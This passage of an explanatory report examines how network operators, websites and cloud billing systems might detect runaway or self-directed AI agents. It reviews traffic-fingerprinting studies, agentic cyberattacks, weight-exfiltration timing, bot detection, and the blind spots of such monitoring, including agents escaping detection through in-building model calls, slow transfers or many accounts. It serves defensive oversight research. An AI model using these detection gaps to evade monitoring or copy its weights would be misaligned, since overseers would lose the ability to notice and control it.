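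Zhang and colleagues tested AgentPrint on 50 agents, prompting each one to perform its speciality. It identified the correct agent 86.7% of the time. Its F1 score, which combines precision and detection rate on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.866, and stayed above 0.80 when the traffic included agents that were new to it. AgentPrint also distinguished five kinds of behaviour with 94.1% accuracy.

But AgentPrint monitors the connection between a user and an agent that a company hosts. A self-directed agent may have no user connected to it, and then AgentPrint would have no traffic to analyse.

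Li and colleagues' experiment is closer to the tenant's case. They ran agents on cloud servers and recorded the traffic from the agents' side, collecting 3,114 runs across 20 tasks. They then tested 13 existing traffic-analysis methods, hiding the IP addresses so the methods could not simply learn destinations. A real operator would have those addresses and might do better.

All 13 methods correctly labeled at least 90% of test runs as malicious or innocent, but 189 of the 209 runs were innocent, so a method that never raised an alarm would also have reached 90%. Seven methods missed more than half of the 20 malicious runs. Deep Fingerprinting, one of the better methods, caught 17 and raised two false alarms.

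Detection depended heavily on what the agents were doing. Four methods caught nearly all the attacks on websites, which involve a lot of unusual network activity, but none of the runs in which agents wrote malicious code or tried to evade a sandbox (an isolated environment meant to contain a program). Encryption hides the code, and the rest of the traffic looks much like ordinary programming. Four other methods did relatively well on all three kinds of misuse, so even the less visible kinds leave some trace in network traffic. There were only 20 malicious runs, so each one changes the detection rate by five percentage points.

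Encrypted traffic can also reveal what kind of task a group of agents is working on, which an operator looking for research loops would want to know. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) had teams of two to five agents carry out ten categories of task, including research, coding, bug fixing and contract analysis. Using the encrypted traffic between the agents and their model, a classifier identified the right category about 86% of the time, compared with 10% for random guessing. With traffic from only one agent, its accuracy was 66.5% for teams in which every agent could contact every other, and 78% for teams with a central planner.

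The classifier's score fell from 83% to 52% when it was trained on one way of organising the team and tested on the other, so agents that reorganised themselves could become harder to recognise. Every recording also belonged to one of the ten categories, whereas most traffic on a cloud host would belong to none of them.

These results make claim 2, that the AI is acting as agents, easier to assess than it was with chip records. They help less with the later claims, because none of the three experiments compared agents steered by a person with unsteered ones, or tried to distinguish AI research from other research.

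### Packets and flow records

The experiments used the size and timing of individual packets, but internet providers more often keep flow records, which hold only totals for each connection. Pouryousef and colleagues' results suggest that totals are much less informative. In one test, their classifier had to identify which of ten models had written a reply. It was right 87% of the time using the sizes of the reply's bursts, but only 23% of the time using its total volume.

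Programs also commonly keep one connection open for many requests. If an agent does this, 50 model calls may produce a single flow record, which largely hides the cycle of model calls and tool use.

An operator could record every packet, but a busy link of 100 gigabits per second carries 45 terabytes an hour. Recording only packet sizes and times would take much less storage, and the operator could limit recording to tenants that had already triggered another alarm. Packet analysis is therefore probably better suited to checking tenants already under suspicion than to monitoring a whole cloud.

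### Traces from real break-ins

Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, tracked attackers who used AI agents to break into real organisations (Dekel and Fakterman, 2026, *Recent Trends and Tactics of Agentic AI Attacks*). The study covers more than ten campaigns between July and September 2026, according to *Hackers' AI Agents Ran Real Break-Ins at Machine Speed* (Faisal, 2026). People set the objectives and provided the initial access, then left most of the remaining work to the agents.

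The clearest difference was speed. The median gap between commands was 23.9 seconds while a person was in control and 1.4 seconds once an agent took over. Averages over longer periods can hide this speed. One agent ran about 800 different commands in 140 active minutes, or one every 10.5 seconds. Another campaign had just over 8,000 commands in 12 days, or roughly one every two minutes. An operator would have to look for bursts, since a daily total could look ordinary.

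Agents also left section headers in their commands in every campaign, and notes explaining their reasoning in more than half. *An AI-Assisted Cyber Attack* (Cruz, Bareil and colleagues, 2026) describes an earlier Unit 42 investigation. Investigators in that case found several agents running in parallel and structured files for passing information between sessions, according to eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Helped Breach an Enterprise Network in Under 10 Hours*.

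Few of these traces would be clear in flow records:

| Trace | Flow records | Better source |
|---|---|---|
| Gaps of 1.4 seconds between commands | Only if each command opens a new connection | Command or web-server log |
| Agents working in parallel | Perhaps, as overlapping connections | Log of running programs |
| Regular contact with a service that coordinates the agents | Yes, as repeated connections to one address | Host log that names the program |
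| A rapid survey of a victim's cloud services | Only as connections to the cloud company | The cloud host's identity calls |
| Headers and reasoning notes | No | The commands and scripts themselves |
| Files passed between sessions | No | Files on the machine |

The headers and notes are the most direct evidence of a language model, but telemetry doesn't include them because they are content. An outside observer can sometimes measure speed, but ordinary scripts also run commands in quick succession. Unlike a fixed script, an agent changes its approach when something fails, as one did when it tried five ways to gain higher privileges. But a flow record would seldom show why the next connection was different.

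Logs on a machine can connect network activity to a program. *Detecting Shadow AI* describes Sysmon, a Microsoft monitoring tool that records which programs start, which connections they make and, if the owner enables it, which domain names they look up. A security team could then set an alarm for any program that looks up an AI service's domain name and then opens a command line. This alarm would also flag many authorised coding agents. Monitoring software on an ordinary computer can miss agents inside virtual machines or containers, and it can't monitor those that run entirely in the cloud. A cloud host usually can't install such software on a tenant's machines without the tenant's agreement.

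The Unit 42 cases don't provide a detection rate, because they are all break-ins that analysts had already attributed to agents. Any agent that left no recognisable trace would probably be missing. The agents in these cases were also pursuing goals that people had given them, so the traces are evidence of automation but not of self-direction.

### Copying a model out of the building

A bulk transfer is the easiest event to see in flow records. Agents or thieves would need a copy of a model's parameters, or weights, to run it elsewhere. At two bytes each, 500 billion parameters occupy one terabyte, or 8 trillion bits. A connection carrying one billion bits a second would take about 2.2 hours to move them.

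Sampling does little to hide a transfer of this size. A terabyte is about 670 million packets of 1,500 bytes each. A provider that logs one packet in a thousand would still log about 670,000, enough to estimate the total accurately.

The harder problem is that many innocent transfers are just as large. A company that sends a terabyte of changed files to a backup site every night fills the same connection for the same 2.2 hours. But backups normally go to the same address at about the same time each night, so an alarm for large transfers to *new* destinations would stop going off for them after the first few nights. It would still go off when a company changed its backup supplier or moved a large dataset, and when AI developers copied weights to new sites to serve customers, which they do regularly. The operator can at least ask the tenant what the file was, and the tenant should be able to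 answer.

How long the operator has to react depends on the size of the model and the speed of the connection:

| Parameters | Size at two bytes each | At 10 megabits/s | At 1 gigabit/s | At 100 gigabits/s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 14 GB | 3.1 hours | 1.9 minutes | 1.1 seconds |
| 70 billion | 140 GB | 31 hours | 19 minutes | 11 seconds |
| 500 billion | 1 TB | 9.3 days | 2.2 hours | 80 seconds |

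On a fast data-centre connection, an alarm that sounded after the transfer would come too late to prevent the loss. BusinessWorld's *AI-driven cyberattacks now breach systems in 72 minutes, study finds* reports that, across more than 750 incidents in 2025, attackers needed 72 minutes to take data out, down from 285 the year before. A daily review of traffic totals would be too slow for most such cases.

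One remedy is to slow the transfer down. In May 2025 Anthropic announced limits on the rate of outbound traffic from the systems that hold its models' weights, as part of stricter security for Claude Opus 4. Because the weights are large, a thief would have to keep sending data long enough that security staff could notice and block it. At 10 megabits a second, copying the one-terabyte model would take more than nine days. The operator would also need to add up traffic over days or weeks, since a slow transfer may never look unusual in any one hour.

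Upload volume is much less useful for small models. The tenant in the example develops small language models, and an agent could upload one with 7 billion parameters in under two minutes at a gigabit a second. The upload would be about as large as a few high-definition films. Runaway agents also don't have to copy a model, because they could keep calling one through an AI service for as long as they could charge it to someone's account.

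### Agents and model in the same data centre

If model calls never leave the building where the agents run, an outside observer can learn nothing from them. An internet provider would see no packets from streamed replies, no growing requests and no lookups of an AI service's domain name. If the agents and the model run on different machines, the cloud host may still have flow records of the calls, provided it logs internal traffic. If they share one machine, the calls may not cross the host's network at all.

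Pouryousef and colleagues' teams of agents used a model on the same server, and the researchers recorded traffic on the server's loopback interface, which a computer uses to send messages to itself. The 86% accuracy therefore came from traffic that no internet provider would have carried. Recording it in a real case would require access to the machine, and anyone with that access might well be able to read the agents' logs too.

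A similar problem can arise without moving the model. Unit 42 warns that attackers can take over a company's AI services and use them to run an attack, hiding the agents' model calls among expected traffic and leaving the company with the bill. A runaway agent inside an AI developer wouldn't need to take over anything, because calls to the developer's models are already among the most ordinary traffic on its network.

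The agents' traffic to outside tools, such as websites, code repositories and software downloads, still crosses the boundary. Li and colleagues tested eight of their methods on traffic with the model calls removed. The methods still sorted runs into five broad kinds of work with 39% to 63% accuracy, on average only about four percentage points worse than with all the traffic. So an internet provider might learn something about agents that often go online, even if it can't see the calls to their model. It would have much less traffic to analyze from agents that trained small models on data already in the building.

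## Can a website tell agents from people, and steered agents from self-directed ones?

A website can see much more about a visiting agent than the networks in between can. It decrypts the agent's request and can run a small program in the visitor's browser to identify the type of machine. *Bot management* uses this information to recognise automated visitors and decide whether to admit, slow or block them. Companies were selling it long before AI agents existed. Cloudflare, a content delivery network and major supplier of bot management, served 22.7% of websites in May 2026, according to a count cited in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot* (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026).

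### How one visit gets a score

Suppose one of the tenant's agents opens a forum page at 03:12 and posts a question. The forum's bot-management system can check five things, roughly in the order below. The last column shows the same visit by an agent that someone runs in a browser on their own laptop.

| Step | What the site checks | Agent on a rented server | Agent in its owner's browser |
|---|---|---|---|
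| 1. Address | Who owns the IP address, and whether it has a record of abuse | Data centre | Home broadband |
| 2. Handshake | Which software opened the encrypted connection | Unlike any common browser | Same as the owner's Chrome |
| 3. Declared identity | The browser name in the request, and any signature | "Chrome", unsigned | "Chrome", unsigned |
| 4. Browser checks | Screen size, fonts, processor cores and so on | 32 cores, no fonts | Ordinary laptop |
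| 5. Behaviour | Typing, scrolling, pointer movement and pace of requests | Text appears instantly | Text appears instantly |

The agent on the server looks suspicious from the first step because it identifies itself as Chrome but its handshake doesn't match Chrome's. The agent on the laptop shows no suspicious signs until the fifth step.

The handshake check can use JA4, which condenses details such as the encryption methods the visitor's software offers into a short code. In Fayolle and colleagues' tests, OpenAI's browsing agent, ChatGPT Agent, offered 28 methods and had a code that no other tool shared.

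A website can also spot an agent when the signals it collects contradict each other. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) found that ChatGPT Agent sometimes reported that it was running on a Mac but pasted text with Ctrl+V instead of the Mac shortcut, Cmd+V.

The pace of requests is harder to interpret, because many people may share one address. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) gives the example of a site that allows each visitor 10 requests a second, but allows 100 from an address that seems to belong to a VPN, which carries many users' traffic.

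The system then combines the evidence. Lee and Elmore's *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* describes two verdicts that Cloudflare gives on automated requests. "Definitely automated" means that the request matched a known sign of a bot, and "likely automated" means that a machine-learning model predicted the request was automated. The site's owner can then block the request, delay it or require a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to be easy for people and hard for programs.

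### Tests on agents and on people

In January and February 2026, Fayolle and colleagues sent 12 tools, six of them AI agents, to test websites protected by common defences. Two of the agents, OpenClaw and Claude for Chrome, got past every defence with at least one of the models they ran on, and newer models have since replaced those. Cloudflare's free bot blocker let in simple scraping programs that openly identified themselves, apparently because it blocked only known data centres and the visits came from a university's addresses.

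The agents were still recognisable. Fayolle and colleagues trained a random forest to work out which tool, or whether a person, had made each visit:

| Evidence used | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Handshake | 45.4% |
| Address | 59.6% |
| Address and handshake | 80.6% |
| Browser checks | 93.1% |
| All of these | 99.3% |

An internet provider or cloud host can also see the address and the handshake. Those two were enough to identify every cloud-based agent in the test, but agents running on the researchers' own machines were often mistaken for one another. Browser checks could tell these local agents apart, but the checks need a program on the visited page, so only the website or its delivery network can run them. Modes meant to hide an agent often made it easier to spot because they introduced inconsistencies.

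The study says little about errors on real people. Human visitors passed every defence, but they were the researchers themselves, using two Linux computers.

Wang and colleagues tested a broader sample of 56 students, who used their own machines. The students and seven AI agents booked flights, shopped and posted in a forum on a test site. People took longer over each keystroke and varied more. They also moved the pointer across the screen, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to the target. A classifier using this behaviour reached an F1 score above 0.999, compared with 0.82 for browser checks alone.

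That result depended on the classifier having seen the tasks in training. When Wang and colleagues left one task out of the training data and tested on it, the score for behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80. Adding browser checks brought it back to at least 0.93. The classifier had also trained on all seven agents, so the test doesn't show how well it would handle an agent it hadn't seen.

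With both kinds of evidence, it made no mistakes on familiar tasks. But the test included only about 109 human sessions, so the true false-positive rate could still be as high as 2.7%. On a site with a million human visits a day, that rate would wrongly flag 27,000 of them. The students were also probably easier to recognise as human than some other people. Cloudflare mentions screen-reader users and employees whose companies route all their traffic through a proxy, and either group might look automated.

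Cloudflare's free tools fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, which appears in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots and probably identified itself. Neither experiment tested Precursor, a newer Cloudflare product that monitors behaviour throughout a visit. Lee and Elmore give a vendor's figure of 206 million Precursor evaluations in one day across 73,438 sites, but don't report how often it mistook a person for a machine.

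### Signed requests

A site wouldn't need to guess about agents that reliably identified themselves. A browser name is easy to copy, so a proposal called Web Bot Auth uses cryptographic signatures instead. Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the current draft, which works as follows:

1. The agent's provider creates a pair of keys. It keeps the private key, which makes signatures, and publishes the public key, which checks them, at a web address.
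2. The agent signs part of each request, including the name of the site it is visiting and an expiry time, and adds the web address where the site can find the public key.
3. The site fetches the public key and checks the signature.

A successful check shows that the sender of the request holds a key published at that address. According to the draft, this "says nothing about who operates the Agent" or "whether the Agent is benign". An agent can also abandon one address and set up another. Meunier and Major accept this because the protocol is meant for honest agents that want sites to recognise them.

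Cloudflare says that it, OpenAI, Google and Amazon's cloud business already sign requests from their platforms. Wang and colleagues list four agents that don't sign theirs, including Perplexity's Comet and OpenAI's Atlas. An unsigned request is therefore weak evidence of bad intent.

Signatures might help most with runaway agents that nobody had designed to hide. If a company's systems signed every agent's requests automatically, they would keep signing the requests of an agent that had exceeded its instructions. A website receiving strange requests could then find out which company to contact, although the signature would not show that anything had gone wrong.

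### Whose agent, and what does it want?

Automated traffic is now too common to be suspicious in itself. Cloudflare's *The bot-dominated Internet* puts bots at nearly a third of all internet activity. VPN Central's *Bots Now Outpace Humans in Cloudflare’s Web Page Traffic Data* reports that by June 2026 bots were requesting more web pages than people were. That count excludes video, apps and email. Wang and colleagues cite a Cloudflare figure that AI bots alone made up 8.7% of web-page traffic in 2025. All these figures come from Cloudflare, which sells bot protection, and their accuracy depends on its methods of telling bots from people.

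Much agent traffic is welcome. A shop that blocks an agent sent by a customer to buy something loses a sale, while a person committing fraud by hand passes any test for being human. Cloudflare therefore argues that sites should ask what a visitor is doing and whether the site can support it. For an operator looking for runaway agents, the equivalent questions are who controls the agent and whether that person wanted it to do what it is doing.

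A dispute in August 2025 showed how hard it is to answer both questions from network signals. Cloudflare accused the AI search company Perplexity of "stealth crawling", removed it from its list of verified bots and introduced ways to block the traffic. According to The Verge Today, Perplexity replied that Cloudflare had wrongly attributed to it 3 to 6 million daily requests from BrowserBase, a cloud browser service for AI agents that Perplexity said it used only occasionally. Perplexity also said its agents fetched pages only when users made specific requests.

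The argument about BrowserBase is over who ordered the requests. Customers who rent browsers from the same company probably have similar addresses, handshakes and browser settings, so those signals may identify the company better than the customer. BrowserBase's billing records could identify the customer, but a website doesn't have them. Perplexity's point about user requests concerns their purpose, which is no easier to establish. Cloudflare acknowledges that a site can't tell whether a page it serves will go into one person's private report or into the training data of a model with a million users.

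Fingerprinting can sometimes identify the model behind an agent. In *Known By Their Actions*, Lugoloobi, Marro and colleagues (2026) had 14 models shop online and research questions through the same harness, the program that turns a model's decisions into clicks and keystrokes. A classifier recognised individual models from the order and timing of these actions, with F1 scores between 0.45 and 0.96. On a different harness, it did little better than guessing unless its training data had included both harnesses. Even a correct identification would only narrow the search, since a popular model has many customers.

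Privacy measures may make ownership harder to trace. Cloudflare supports tokens that let a visitor prove, for example, that it has solved a challenge, without revealing its identity or linking its visits. This protects people from tracking, but it would also make it harder for an operator to tell whether a thousand visits came from a thousand customers or from one population of agents. The operator could still link some of the visits by address and timing.

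In bot management, human pointer movements are a small clue to steering, because they suggest that somebody is present. Their absence shows much less, since the owner may be typing instructions to the agent in another window. Lee and Elmore report that control often passes from a person to an agent and back within a single visit, as when a shopper chooses the goods and leaves an assistant to pay.

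### Moltbook's agents and their owners

Moltbook, a social network meant only for AI agents, opened in late January 2026. Its members soon seemed to be directing themselves. They debated whether they were conscious, founded a religion based on crustaceans and wrote manifestos against humanity.

The security company Wiz found that anyone could read and alter Moltbook's database. Wiz's *Hacking Moltbook* reports that the site's 1.5 million registered agents belonged to about 17,000 human owners, an average of 88 each. One person could register any number of agents. Moltbook also could not check that an "agent" was an AI, so a person could post as one by sending an ordinary web request. Wiz concluded that the network was "largely humans operating fleets of bots".

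The ratio alone doesn't establish that, because it only shows who registered the accounts. Someone who registers 88 agents may then leave them to act on their own. Most accounts may also never have done anything. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) collected every public post from the first fourteen days and 11.6% of the comments, and found 55,932 active accounts, less than 4% of the number registered.

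### Regular posting as a sign of autonomy

Li tried to separate agents acting alone from those that people were prompting. Moltbook's agents ran on OpenClaw, which wakes an agent at set intervals, typically every four hours or more, to read the site and decide whether to post. Li reasoned that an agent left to this "heartbeat" would post at regular intervals, and that a person telling it to post would make the timing irregular.

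The measure is the coefficient of variation (CoV), the standard deviation of the gaps between posts divided by their mean. These two invented accounts both post every four hours on average:

| Account | Gaps between posts, in hours | Mean | Standard deviation | CoV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0, 4.5, 4.0, 3.5, 4.0 | 4.0 | 0.3 | 0.08 |
| B | 0.2, 0.3, 12.0, 0.5, 7.0 | 4.0 | 4.8 | 1.2 |

Li classed accounts with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1.0 as human-influenced, so A would be autonomous and B human-influenced. The method needs at least five posts, which ruled out most accounts:

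| Li's class | Accounts | Share of those classified | Share of all active accounts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomous | 1,510 | 15.3% | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | 2,941 | 29.9% | 5.3% |
| Human-influenced | 5,387 | 54.8% | 9.6% |
| Too few posts | 46,094 | – | 82.4% |

Li also traced six themes that drew attention outside the site, including the religion and the claims of consciousness. None began with a clearly autonomous account, and Li concluded that people had driven most of them.

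Li had no accounts whose true status was known, so nobody knows how many of the labels are right. Regularity was unrelated to promotional language in the posts or to the kind of Twitter account that owned the agent. Li therefore relied mainly on an outage to validate the method.

Moltbook went offline on 31 January after the security breach and returned on 3 February, when owners had to reconnect their agents. Of the accounts that posted in the first six hours, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this to confirm that human-steered agents came back first. But elsewhere in the paper, Li attributes a rise in regular posting after the restart to agents on a heartbeat resuming before people did. These explanations contradict each other. If every agent needed its owner's help to return, the order may only reflect which owners were paying attention.

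The outage may also have distorted the labels. Li gives its length as 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. If an agent posted exactly every four hours, with ten gaps before the outage and ten after it, one 44-hour gap would raise its CoV from 0 to about 1.4, and it would be labelled "human-influenced". Li describes removing gaps of less than a second, but doesn't mention removing the gap left by the outage.

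The result also depends on when the counting is done. Across successive three-day windows, the autonomous share ranged from 9.2% to 47.9%.

Timing gave better evidence that several accounts were working together. Four accounts wrote 32.4% of the comments collected in the first part of the study, nearly all of them on 5 February. When two or more of the four commented on the same post, the median gap between them was 12 seconds. Unrelated accounts would be very unlikely to comment this close together on hundreds of posts, so a shared script is a good explanation. Li attributes all four accounts to one person, though the variety of their comments also fits several people. A website could use the same test to find coordinated agents, but it would also find ordinary bot farms.

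### Why a scheduled script passes

A script that posts the weather forecast every four hours has a CoV close to zero, so Li's method would class it as autonomous, although it contains no AI and makes no decisions. Moltbook could well have had such accounts, given what Wiz found about its checks. Li acknowledges that a person could also imitate a heartbeat by prompting an agent on a schedule.

Even for a real agent, a steady rhythm shows only that it is following a timer. On Moltbook, the site's settings file specified the minimum interval and suggested topics, so the agents with the steadiest rhythm may have been the ones following their instructions most closely.

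An agent that chose when to act could easily fail the test. If it posted whenever it found something relevant, and relevant things turned up at random, the gaps between its posts would have a CoV of about 1, on the border of the human-influenced class. Li left comments out of the calculation for a similar reason, since agents make them in response to others. The method is therefore likely to miss the agents that matter most in a search for self-direction.

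Timing within a session, such as instant typing, is evidence of automation but not of self-direction. The same is true of the rapid commands in the Unit 42 break-ins.

An operator could learn more about steering from an agent's timing if it could compare that timing with something the owner does, such as logging in. If an agent's bursts of work regularly follow its owner's logins, someone is probably directing it. If it keeps working for a month after the last login, nobody has been supervising it through that account, but it may still be doing what its owner set it up to do.

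## What do billing and fraud signals catch?

The company that bills for an agent's computing has payment and login records that a website lacks. Cloud companies already search such records for people who break into customers' accounts to mine cryptocurrency. This is the closest working precedent for detecting runaway agents, because in both cases a program uses computing in ways that the responsible people never authorised, and the host has to notice without reading the customer's data.

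### Mining on stolen accounts

Cryptocurrency mining software repeats one calculation with different inputs and earns coins when it finds a valid answer. Most miners join a *pool*, which combines the work of many machines and shares the coins among its members. Microsoft pointed out in 2023 that mining on rented cloud machines is unprofitable. Criminals therefore use other people's accounts, and Microsoft had seen attacks that ran up more than $300,000 in charges.

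Amazon's cloud business, AWS, found a large cryptomining campaign in November 2025. According to AWS's *GuardDuty Extended Threat Detection uncovers cryptomining campaign on Amazon EC2*, the intruders logged in with stolen credentials and had miners running within 10 minutes. They created 14 groups of machines, each starting with 20 and able to grow to 999, and sometimes more than 50 clusters for smaller jobs.

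Such attacks produce several signals, but runaway agents would probably share only some of them:

| Signal | Why a mining thief produces it | Would runaway agents? |
|---|---|---|
| Many new machines at once | The thief earns only until someone notices | Perhaps, if they can create machines |
| Regions or chips the customer has never used | The thief takes whatever the account allows | Only if they run short elsewhere |
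| Steady full load | The calculation rarely has to wait | Often not, since agents wait for tools and results |
| Connections to a known mining pool | The pool hands out work and collects answers | No, unless they mine |
| Login from an unusual place | The thief is not the customer | No, if they use the tenant's own credentials |

In one attack that Microsoft investigated, the intruder created all the machines in about three hours. The intruder's user accounts had never created a machine, and the customer had never rented GPUs. Microsoft argues that thieves have to work this fast because mining is profitable only if they start many machines quickly, but runaway agents may not need to hurry.

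Contact with a known mining pool is the most specific signal of cryptomining, since few businesses have any reason to connect to one. Runaway agents have no equivalent telltale destination, because they contact the same AI services and code repositories as everybody else.

AWS engineers first identified the campaign when they saw similar techniques in many accounts, a pattern no single customer could have noticed. But even a cloud company can miss this kind of abuse. In a separate report, Microsoft describes attackers who took over poorly secured student and pay-as-you-go accounts and often blended in well enough to escape basic detection.

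### How often do detectors catch miners?

AWS calls its detection "highly effective" but gives no detection rate or false-positive rate for the campaign. The available rates come from experiments.

Gangwal, Piazzetta and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC*, used the counters built into ordinary processors to detect mining. On each of two laptops, they recorded 11 cryptocurrencies being mined and 11 other demanding tasks, including video calls and a game. Their best classifier distinguished mining from other work with 99.9% to 100% accuracy, and five seconds of data were enough. But there were only 550 non-mining recordings per laptop, so the true false-positive rate could still be about 0.5%. A profile learned on one processor model was useless on another, which would be a nuisance for a cloud host with many processor models.

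In *CryptoGuard*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2025) later ran 123 samples of real mining malware on virtual machines like those that cloud providers rent out. A simple rule that flagged any program using more than 10% of the processor caught 64% to 81% of the mining activity. Some miners deliberately run slowly to stay below such limits. CryptoGuard instead examines system calls, the requests that programs make to the operating system. The better of its two versions caught 91% to 98% of the mining activity.

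An earlier CryptoGuard stage that checks whole machines wrongly flagged about 1% to 6% of clean ones. The clean machines ran common web and database software, so this rate may not hold for a company that trains AI models. Park and colleagues trained this stage on the first part of their recordings and tested it on the last part, which is easier than detecting a new miner. System calls are also visible only from inside the machine, which a host often cannot access.

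Chakravorty and Elsayed (2026) say in *Empirical Evaluation of Machine Learning for Cloud Cryptojacking Detection* that nobody has published labelled records of cryptocurrency mining in real clouds, so they tested six classifiers on two general datasets of network attacks. In the first dataset, about 3% of test events were attacks. Five of the classifiers caught 96.6% of these attacks but also flagged 3.8% of innocent events, so only about 43% of their alarms were correct. The sixth was correct in 99% of its alarms but missed more than a quarter of the attacks.

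In the second collection, the classifiers were more than 99.5% accurate when the training and test data contained the same types of attack. Their accuracy fell to between 77% and 80% on a test set that included unfamiliar types, and they caught only 61% to 68% of the attacks in it. None of these attacks was cloud mining, so the exact figures may not carry over, but a detector for runaway agents would also have to recognize unfamiliar behavior, with even fewer examples to train on.

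Chakravorty and Elsayed also found that near-perfect scores can come from an accident of how the data was gathered. One classifier reached 99.996% accuracy on the first collection before they removed its time stamps and other identifying details. The attacks in that collection came in blocks of time, so the classifier could learn when they happened instead of what they looked like.

### How a spending alarm works

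A spending-anomaly detector doesn't need examples of attacks. It compares each customer's bill with that customer's own past, in three steps:

1. **Forecast.** Predict today's spending from earlier spending, allowing for regular patterns such as quiet weekends.
2. **Residual.** Subtract the forecast from the actual bill.
3. **Threshold.** Raise an alarm if the residual is much larger than usual for this customer.

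Suppose a tenant's bill has been about $10,000 every Tuesday. The detector forecasts each Tuesday's bill as the average of the previous four. Past residuals have a standard deviation of $800, and the operator sets the threshold at three times that, or $2,400. Then the tenant launches a popular product on a Tuesday and its bill doubles:

| Tuesday | Bill | Forecast | Residual | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
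| Launch day | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | Yes |
| 1 week later | $20,000 | $12,500 | $7,500 | Yes |
| 2 weeks later | $20,000 | $15,000 | $5,000 | Yes |
| 3 weeks later | $20,000 | $17,500 | $2,500 | Yes |
| 4 weeks later | $20,000 | $20,000 | $0 | No |

The detector correctly flags unusual spending, but the tenant has done nothing wrong. The alarms stop after four weeks because the forecast has risen to match the new spending, and they would stop just as soon if a thief had doubled the bill. Slow growth might never trigger an alarm. A bill that rose by 2% a week would double in 35 weeks with the residual still below $1,000.

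The operator can learn more by applying the same steps to each item on the bill. After a product launch, most of the growth would probably come from machines that serve customers in the usual regions, and their usage would rise and fall with the working day. Mining on a stolen account would more likely add new types of machine in new regions. An itemised bill would not settle the case of the tenant with 200 accelerators, because a planned push to finish a new model would also use more chip time.

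Security companies already allow for this ambiguity. Vectra AI's *Azure Cryptomining* describes an alert for newly created powerful machines and lists AI model training among the legitimate causes. Palo Alto Networks' *Abnormal Allocation of compute resources in multiple regions* describes an alert that compares an account's activity in 30-minute windows with a baseline built over 30 days. The company suspects mining when this alert goes off, but rates its severity only as "Informational".

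Combining records can rule out some innocent cases. MITRE ATT&CK's *Modify Cloud Compute Infrastructure*, an entry in a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, recommends checking logins, changes to settings and newly created machines together. A sudden request for a higher limit is more suspicious if it comes from an unfamiliar login and many new machines follow. This would help much less with agents that a tenant had authorized to create machines, since their logins would be familiar.

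### Finding accounts that belong together

A spending alarm monitors one account at a time, so a group of agents could avoid it by spreading its work over many accounts. To catch this, fraud teams look for accounts that share details. If accounts A and B use the same payment card, and B and C connect from the same unusual IP address, all three may belong to one group even though A and C share nothing directly. A shared detail is stronger evidence when it is rare. Thousands of unrelated people may share a university's IP address, so treating that as a link would wrongly group them together.

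In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. They allegedly did this to train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called *distillation*. The accounts averaged only about 670 exchanges each, so many of them may have looked unremarkable on their own.

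Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through shared payment methods, identical traffic patterns and coordinated timing. Moonshot's request metadata matched the public profiles of its senior staff. MiniMax's activity matched its public product plans, and it moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release. Anthropic says it has high confidence in all three attributions, but doesn't report how many innocent accounts the same methods would have linked.

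A cloud host that rented machines to the same customers could have collected some of this evidence, but not all of it:

| Evidence | Anthropic | Cloud host |
|---|---|---|
| Payment methods | Yes | Yes, for its own bills |
| IP addresses | Yes | Yes |
| Timing and volume of requests | Yes | Yes, if it keeps flow records |
| Metadata inside the requests | Yes | Mostly not, because of encryption |
| Prompts | Yes | No |

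The prompts were important because they revealed the purpose. Anthropic gives the example of a request for expert data analysis that looked ordinary until variations of it arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. A cloud host would have seen hundreds of busy accounts with similar timing, which could equally have been one company's customer-service software.

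A shared card or address may correctly link a group of accounts but identify only the reseller running them, not the people using them. Anthropic reports that the developers bought access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the developers' requests with those of unrelated customers.

For runaway agents, linking accounts is probably most useful once an operator suspects one account, because it helps show how many others are involved. It is weak evidence on its own, because a company that gives each of its 500 agents a separate account and pays for them all with one card would produce an obvious but harmless cluster.

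### Stolen access to AI models

Thieves can also steal access to an AI model, which is called *LLMjacking*. They may use a stolen key to a commercial service or find a model that its owner left open to the internet. Sysdig, a cloud security company, cites a count of roughly 175,000 exposed servers running Ollama, a popular program for hosting models. On 12 June 2026, its researchers saw an attacker use an exposed model to direct an automated hacking tool.

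A more ambitious example became public in October. Researchers at the security company Symantec had set up a decoy that looked like an unprotected AI service. During the summer, an attack tool connected to it and sent its complete instructions, apparently for a real model to carry out. *Symantec Uncovers AI Agent Hijacking Models for Autonomous Attacks* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the attack tool was an agent built to search for exposed models and use them to plan further attacks. The agent had about 74 tools for work such as scanning for targets, stealing credentials and installing cryptocurrency miners.

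The agent had permission to take up to 100,000 steps without human approval. That would take about 39 hours at 1.4 seconds per command, the median pace of the agents that Unit 42 tracked. People had chosen the agent's goals, supplied its tools and told it not to ask for approval, so it was self-directed, as Poireault calls it, only in its individual steps.

Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, notes that Symantec's decoy captured the instructions without running them. A day later, a request from a different address delivered a script for installing mining software, which the decoy didn't run either. The evidence shows what the operators wanted the agent to do, but not whether it succeeded.

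Billing records would reveal some of this theft. If an agent uses a stolen key to a commercial service, each request adds to the owner's bill, which may trigger a spending alarm. But a machine rented by the hour costs the same whether it is busy or idle, so if the agent uses a model on one, the owner's invoice may not change. The host would need chip counters or network records to detect the extra work.

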